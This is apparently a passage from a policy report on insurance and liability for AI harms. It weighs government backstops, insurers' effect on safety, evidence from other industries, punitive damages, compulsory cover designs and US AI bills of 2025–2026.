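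CSIS suggests that a backstop would cost nothing if AI turned out to be insurable without it, because it would never trigger. The government would make no payments in that case, but a free backstop could still lead developers and insurers to take more risk from the start. They would know that the government would cover their largest losses, even if no disaster ever happened.

In reply to the subsidy objection, Trout argues that governments are exposed whether or not they make a formal promise. After a disaster, no government could credibly refuse to help the victims or rescue a critical industry, and companies know this. An explicit program at least lets the government collect money beforehand and set conditions. This is a strong argument against doing nothing, but it doesn't justify a free guarantee, which would leave taxpayers with the same exposure and could encourage companies to take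 more risk.

Existing programs charge for risk poorly or not at all. The terrorism program collects nothing in advance. The U.S. Code sets the nuclear fee at $30 a year for each thousand kilowatts of a reactor's heat output, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can reduce it. The operator of a reactor that produces 3 million kilowatts of heat would pay at most $90,000 a year, whatever the reactor's safety record. Trout points out that such a fee can't have encouraged operators to be careful about anything except reactor size. Trout and colleagues note that Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest profit, but any fee above zero would have done so over decades without a catastrophe.

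While the probabilities remain so uncertain, attaching conditions to government protection may work better than charging fees for it. Trout and colleagues suggest that the government could demand security measures and disclosure from any developer it protects. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons or attack computer networks. Private insurers can't run those tests, and the scores would help them price the layers of coverage below the government's.

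## Whether insurance makes AI safer

Insurers can try to prevent harm as well as pay for it. They can inspect customers' systems, charge careful customers less, and refuse to cover anyone who doesn't meet a safety standard. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, compare this to early fire insurance in Philadelphia, which rewarded safer building. But insurance also gives customers less reason to be careful, and either effect can be larger.

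Suppose a disaster would bankrupt an AI developer, so that it would pay for only a quarter of the harm. Two safeguards would each prevent $8 million of expected harm a year, one at an annual cost of $1 million and the other at $3 million. Without insurance, each safeguard reduces the developer's expected payments by only $2 million a year, so it adopts only the cheaper one. Now suppose the law requires the developer to buy insurance that covers all the harm.

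| Situation | Safeguards the developer adopts | Expected harm left per year |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | The $1 million one | $8 million |
| Full cover, and the insurer can check the safeguards | Both | $0 |
| Full cover, but the insurer can't check them | Neither | $16 million |

If an insurer can check a developer's safeguards, it takes $8 million off the premium for each one. Otherwise it charges the same premium with or without them, and the developer drops the safeguard it already had.

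Many of the people who expect insurers to make AI safer work in insurance. Trout works for the AI insurance firm AIUC, which Dattani and Kvist co-founded. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* has several other authors who work for insurers or brokers. Trout says that the research for the 2025 paper on regulation by insurance was complete before the move to AIUC and that the firm did not fund it. The best-known critics, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, are academics.

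### Trout's framework

In the 2025 paper, Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm only where something already makes firms too careless. If a firm judged its risks correctly and paid for all the harm it caused, insurance could only weaken its incentive to be careful. Trout therefore first looks for problems an insurer could correct.

| Problem in the AI industry | What an insurer could do about it |
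|---|---|
| Each developer pays for its own safety research, but rivals share the benefits | Fund research that helps all its customers |
| The race for market share rewards speed | Hold every customer to a minimum standard |
| One company's accident could discredit the whole industry | Put pressure on the most careless developers |
| Overconfident founders ignore rare disasters | Charge for those disasters every year |
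| A disaster could cost more than the developer owns | Charge for the full harm, if the law requires cover |

Trout considers the last problem minor for the largest companies. A $20 billion judgment, about the most that private insurers could cover for one firm, would not bankrupt Google or Microsoft, though in 2025 it would probably have bankrupted several AI start-ups. Research is a different kind of problem because liability can make a developer pay for the risks it creates, but doesn't reward it for discoveries that its rivals can use. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and co-author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, explains this in a post for the Institute for Law & AI.

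Whether insurers make the effort to assess safety depends on the customer, the risk, the insurer and the competition. Checking one large customer costs less than checking thousands of small ones, and insurers told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get far more attention. An insurer covering many small losses can adjust its prices as claims come in, but a catastrophe might ruin it before it could adjust, so it has more reason to study catastrophic risks in advance. Insurers have less reason to study injuries that take decades to appear, because the customer may no longer exist by then.

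Whether insurance makes AI safer also depends on the liability rule. Where victims have to prove negligence, an insurer may save more from a good legal defence than from a safer product. Because courts tend to judge a firm by what its industry normally does, a monopoly insurer could also keep claims down by discouraging improvements that would raise the standard for all its customers. Trout prefers strict liability, under which the firm pays even if it took reasonable care, because this rule leaves less to argue about in court.

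### Evidence from other industries

Supporters of insurance often cite long declines in accidents. For example, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) cites a 50 percent fall in US workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945 and a 90 percent fall in road deaths per mile over the twentieth century. Insurers did inspect factories, pay for crash tests and lobby for airbags. But machines, medicine and regulation changed over the same years, and employers had become liable for injuries in the 1910s, so these figures can't show how much of the decline came from insurers.

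Anaesthesia is a clearer example of how claims data can prevent injuries. In the 1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists began its Closed Claims Project, in which doctors read insurers' files on finished malpractice claims. They found many deaths and brain injuries from breathing problems that better monitoring might have caught. Devices that measure a patient's blood oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide became standard. Trout and colleagues credit the project with helping to reduce deaths sharply, lower premiums and make cover easier to get.

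The project had no comparison group, however, and the share of claims involving death or brain damage had been falling since the 1970s. The doctors' own society analyzed the files, which insurers supplied. The project is good evidence that pooled claims can reveal a preventable cause of injury, but weaker evidence that insurers would act on what they found. AI insurers would also need records as detailed as a patient's chart, and they could learn only from people who had noticed an injury and made a claim.

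Nuclear insurers also inspect the plants they cover. Trout reports that serious safety incidents at US plants have fallen more than tenfold and gives insurers much of the credit. But government inspectors visit the same plants, the operators have their own safety organisation, and every plant must carry insurance, so there are no uninsured plants to compare. The insurers' ratings agree with the regulator's reports, which suggests that their inspectors can recognise a dangerous plant but also makes it harder to tell what their inspections add.

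Pollution insurance has produced better tests. Trout cites Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011), who studied leaks from underground fuel tanks over 14 years. Leaks fell by more than 20 percent in a state that closed its government clean-up fund and left tank owners to buy private insurance. Private insurers charged more for old, leak-prone tanks, so owners replaced or closed them. The study shows that premiums can change behaviour when the insurer can see what makes a loss likely. Because it compares risk-priced insurance with public cover that ignored risk, it doesn't show that insured owners are more careful than uninsured ones.

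Other studies are less encouraging. Trout reports that insurance for frequent, low-level pollution has sometimes increased it and at best reduced it slightly. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith (2006) found that insurers of company directors often do little to prevent misconduct.

### Whether low claims mean less harm

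Loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) vary widely among cyber insurers, and the best quarter have much lower ratios than the rest. Suppose a typical insurer pays $50 million in claims on $100 million in premiums, a loss ratio of 50 percent, while one in the best quarter has a loss ratio of 30 percent. The second insurer might be better at preventing attacks, but other things could also explain the difference.

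| What the better insurer did | Premiums | Claims | Does total harm fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted only safer customers | $100 million | $30 million | No, if the others buy cover elsewhere |
| Charged more | $167 million | $50 million | No |
| Excluded the costliest attacks | $100 million | $30 million | No |
| Helped its customers to prevent attacks | $100 million | $30 million | Yes |

Luck could also explain some of it, because a single large claim can sharply raise a small insurer's loss ratio for the year. Loss ratios alone can't separate these causes.

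A study of American drivers by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman shows how much selection can matter. Some car insurers offer drivers a chance of a discount if they let a device record how they drive. Safer drivers were more likely to accept, and they became 30 percent safer while the insurer monitored them. Suppose an average driver costs $1,000 a year in claims, and the drivers who volunteer would have cost $800 without monitoring. If monitoring cuts their claims by 30 percent, they cost $560. Selection accounts for $200 of the $440 difference, and monitoring accounts for $240.

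Dividing the cyber gap this way would require following the same firms before and after they change insurers. Selection might account for the whole gap. Still, selection can reduce harm if some firms that an insurer would reject make improvements to qualify for cover. If 100 firms lack a basic security control and 60 install it to qualify, total harm should fall, even if the other 40 go to a less demanding insurer. The effect would be smaller if most of the 60 would soon have installed it anyway.

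### The sceptics and the replies

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that cyber insurers have tried to reduce risk for more than two decades and largely failed. For most of that time, businesses had to report only attacks that exposed personal data, so insurers knew little about other attacks. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many premiums.

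Insurers also struggle to tell which customers are careful. Most rely on long questionnaires, which might show that a firm uses encryption but not whether it has set it up properly. Brokers and customers resist closer inspection, and an insurer that insists on it risks losing business. Premiums therefore depend mainly on a firm's revenue and industry, and a firm that improves its security often saves little. Insurers that offer discounts for good security can base them only on measures they can check.

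Even insurers' claims files may not show which precautions work, because the lawyers insurers hire sometimes discourage investigators from recording those precautions. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to similarly protect customers from lawsuits without making their systems much safer. They make an exception for self-driving cars, whose crashes are public and could be frequent enough to study. CSIS adds that cyber insurers paid so many ransoms that they arguably helped finance the attackers.

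Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously, and they have agreed on some basic requirements, such as multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits insurers with helping to make that control standard. This is a fair answer to the claim that insurers never learn, although the improvement took about twenty years. Scanning will also be harder to apply to AI, because an outsider who can find an unpatched server can't see a hiring tool's error rate, which appears only in the employer's records.

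Trout also argues that crude prices are useful because premiums that rise with the amount of AI a firm uses discourage excessive use, even when the insurer can't tell good safeguards from bad. Crude pricing may slow a dangerous race, but it doesn't reward developers for being safer. If an insurer charges $10 for every 1,000 tasks, a developer can save money only by running fewer tasks, and a careful developer with many customers would pay more than a reckless one with few.

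Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz raised a different objection in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), which Trout discusses at length. In a competitive market, an insurer that makes a customer safer may not keep the benefit. Suppose it spends $30,000 on improvements that cut a customer's expected claims from $50,000 to $30,000 a year. It needs to keep the customer for at least two years to recover the money, but a rival that spent nothing can offer a lower premium after the first year.

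Abraham and Schwarcz also point out that a deductible works by leaving part of the loss uninsured, so insurance deserves little credit for any care it encourages. Trout accepts that they have a point but replies that even a small deductible can noticeably change behaviour. The objection about competition is harder to answer. Trout proposes limiting competition, because a single insurer for the whole industry would keep the benefits of prevention. Studies of monopoly insurers, including those that cover buildings in parts of Switzerland, find that they spend more on preventing losses. Abraham and Schwarcz themselves accept that specialised insurers can be effective.

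Both sides support disclosure rules, so they agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require incident reports, which would help insurers as well as regulators. Trout wants transparency rules because they would reduce what firms gain by hiding their failures.

### Weil's punitive damages for smaller accidents

Liability premiums leave out any harm too large for the developer to pay for. Weil's solution, which Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* presents, is to make the developer pay earlier, after a smaller accident that could have become a disaster. A court would award the victims ordinary compensation and then add *punitive damages*, which go beyond the victims' losses. To charge for the whole risk, the extra award would have to be

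yearly chance of the disaster × harm it would cause ÷ yearly chance of the smaller accident.

Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster that costs $1 trillion, an expected harm of $100 million a year. The same weakness also has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a $50 million accident. Punitive damages for that accident would be $10 billion, so the developer would pay an average of $100 million a year for the risk of the disaster, even though it could never pay for the disaster itself. A safeguard that halved the chance of both events would save the developer about $50 million a year.

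The proposal could make the smaller accident very hard to insure. A specialist insurer might cover a $50 million loss today, but few could cover the $10.05 billion total with punitive damages. The expected cost of the punitive damages is $100 million a year. If an insurer held capital for this policy alone, and that capital cost 10 percent a year, it would have to add almost $1 billion a year to the premium. Many US states also restrict insurance for punitive damages. If the developer has no insurance and only $2 billion in assets, it can't pay most of the award, and its expected cost falls to about $20 million a year.

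Punitive damages would work better if the warning accidents were more common. If one had a 1 in 10 chance of happening each year, the award would be $1 billion, which this developer could pay. Either way, the court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had not happened, and a tenfold error would make the award ten times too high or too low. A developer would also have a strong reason to hide how close an accident had come to disaster.

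The law would also have to change. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. The punitive award in the example is 200 times the compensation.

### Two designs for compulsory insurance

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has called on governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators do. One of Trout's main arguments for compulsory insurance is that overconfident developers are the least likely to buy enough cover voluntarily. Trout compares two ways to make it compulsory.

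| | Broad cover, which Trout rejects | Narrow cover, which Trout favours |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to buy it | Many developers and deployers | A few leading developers |
| What it covers | Many kinds of harm, mostly small and frequent | Specified catastrophes |
| Required limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Many allowed | None for major risks such as biological attacks or the failure of critical infrastructure |
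| Insuring through the firm's own captive | Allowed | Banned |
| Likely insurer | Competing commercial insurers | A mutual, or a pool that insurers have to join |

Under the broad design, Trout expects insurers to compete for customers, keep prices low and wait to learn about the risk from claims. They would have little reason to inspect thousands of small customers. The largest AI companies would use captive insurers, which wouldn't change the companies' behaviour, and insurers would exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it.

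The narrow design would force someone to study the worst risks in advance, but insurers might refuse to take part. People in the industry told Trout that a few insurers might offer several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year. At those prices, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Trout expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer and threaten to create a compulsory pool if they didn't.

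This design has a serious weakness. If developers can't operate without cover and only one insurer sells it, that insurer could mistakenly stop a safe developer or approve a dangerous one. Trout accepts that it would be a poor result if AI development halted because nobody would insure it.

Trout's job at AIUC doesn't obviously explain the preference for narrow cover, because AIUC sells policies with limits of up to $50 million and would probably gain customers from a broad mandate. Its standards and audits could still become more valuable under either design.

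### When the victims aren't customers

Trout leaves out small, frequent harms mainly on the grounds that the market already discourages many of them. If a power tool keeps injuring its users, they buy another brand. This argument holds only if the injured person is also the customer, or if the customer at least loses something, which is often not the case with community-level harms.

| Harm | Who chooses the product | What the chooser loses |
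|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool wrongly rejects older applicants | The employer | Some good candidates, often without noticing |
| A screening score wrongly rejects tenants | The landlord | Little, if other tenants are waiting |
| A data centre's exhaust makes residents ill | The AI company | Nothing, unless residents or regulators act |
| A companion chatbot worsens a teenager's illness | The teenager | Their health, perhaps without seeing the cause |

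In the first three cases, the chooser has little market incentive to switch. Even in the fourth, the customer may be too young or too ill to judge the product. Trout's framework allows for this by treating harm to outsiders separately, and it gives regular leaks of industrial waste as an example of small, frequent harm of this kind. The framework implies that insurers would have a problem to correct here.

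Trout has better reasons to doubt that insurers would succeed. Checking many small policies is expensive, and lawsuits rarely address harm spread across many people. In the earlier hiring example, wrongful rejections cost applicants $30 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss was only $0.5 million. Suppose a $1 million correction would halve the wrongful rejections, preventing $15 million of harm a year. It would reduce a settlement by only $1.5 million, and the chance of a settlement is 10 percent. If legal costs stayed the same, the insurer would save an average of $150,000 a year, so it wouldn't insist on the correction. If employers had to disclose the errors and settlements covered half of the harm, the correction would reduce a settlement by $7.5 million, and the chance of one would be 40 percent. The insurer would then save an average of $3 million a year and have good reason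 to require the correction.

Insurers might also protect the employer but not the applicants. Shauhin Talesh (2015), whose work Trout cites, found that employment insurers mostly teach companies how to avoid discrimination lawsuits. Better records and more careful rejection letters could reduce claims without changing who gets an interview.

The fuel tanks suggest when insurance can reduce small harms. Yin, Kunreuther and White estimated that the change prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years, saving over $400 million, or roughly $130,000 per leak. These were ordinary local accidents that often harmed neighbours. Insurers could see a tank's age and type, and the owner clearly had to pay for the clean-up. A hiring tool would be closer to this case if employers had to publish its error rates. Broad compulsory cover could therefore help communities, but only after the law had made the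 harm visible and given victims a practical way to claim.

### Laws and bills of 2025 and 2026

None of the US AI laws and bills that CSIS reviews would require AI developers to buy liability insurance. Lawmakers have required it for particular machines. Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927, and almost every other state followed. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance or other means. China's guidelines of March 2026 encourage insurers to offer AI cover, but mainly to speed up AI adoption.

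Recent US measures affect insurance indirectly, through disclosure, audits and liability. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff note that the act caps penalties at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Such a small penalty does little to change a large developer's incentives or its need for insurance. The reports may be more useful to insurers than the penalties, because they can help show which safeguards work.

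Several other measures rely on outside auditors. Some would use *independent verification organisations*, private bodies with a government licence to check AI systems.

| Measure | Status in CSIS's 2026 account | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois frontier AI law | Signed in July 2026 | Leading developers need third-party audits |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-100 | Pilot starts in July 2027 | Voluntary checks count as evidence in lawsuits |
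| California SB 813 | Bill | Certified systems get protection from liability |
| Ohio HB 628 | Bill in committee | Courts presume that the owner of a verified system isn't liable |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Large developers need a licensed check every six months |

Audits could give insurers the information they lack. An insurer that sees the results can charge less for a well-run system and refuse to cover a dangerous one. AIUC already works this way, using quarterly outside evaluations against its own standard. But an audit helps only if it measures the harm the policy covers. For example, an employer's insurer couldn't use a test of whether a model can help build weapons to estimate the risk of age discrimination.

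Protection from liability is a riskier incentive. Under the Ohio bill, someone harmed by a verified system would need clear and convincing evidence that the company had committed intentional misconduct, misled the verifier or hidden a serious risk. If that protection covered the hiring tool, the insurer's expected loss would fall as soon as the tool passed verification, even if it wrongly rejected as many applicants as before. The employer would get a lower premium, and applicants would find it harder to recover anything. Connecticut's approach is more cautious because a court can weigh the certificate against other evidence.

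Weil objects that developers who choose and pay their own verifiers will look for lenient ones, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that a government would license the verifiers and that the Connecticut and Ohio measures ban their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Those rules help, but the verifiers would still depend on developers for business. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the verifier idea, sponsored the CSIS report.

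A stronger liability rule would affect premiums more directly. Weil and Arnold (2025) warn that insurance probably won't make companies pay for the harm they cause unless the companies are liable for it. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the SAFE AI Act, a federal discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, which would avoid relying on verifiers that developers pay.

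The liability rule would help people who have no contract with the developer, including some victims of a catastrophe. Insurers would then have to charge for more of the harm to outsiders, or exclude it. How much the rule helped rejected job applicants would depend on whether a court treated a biased score as the model's "unintended action" or as the employer's decision. Applicants would also still have to find out that the software had rejected them unfairly.
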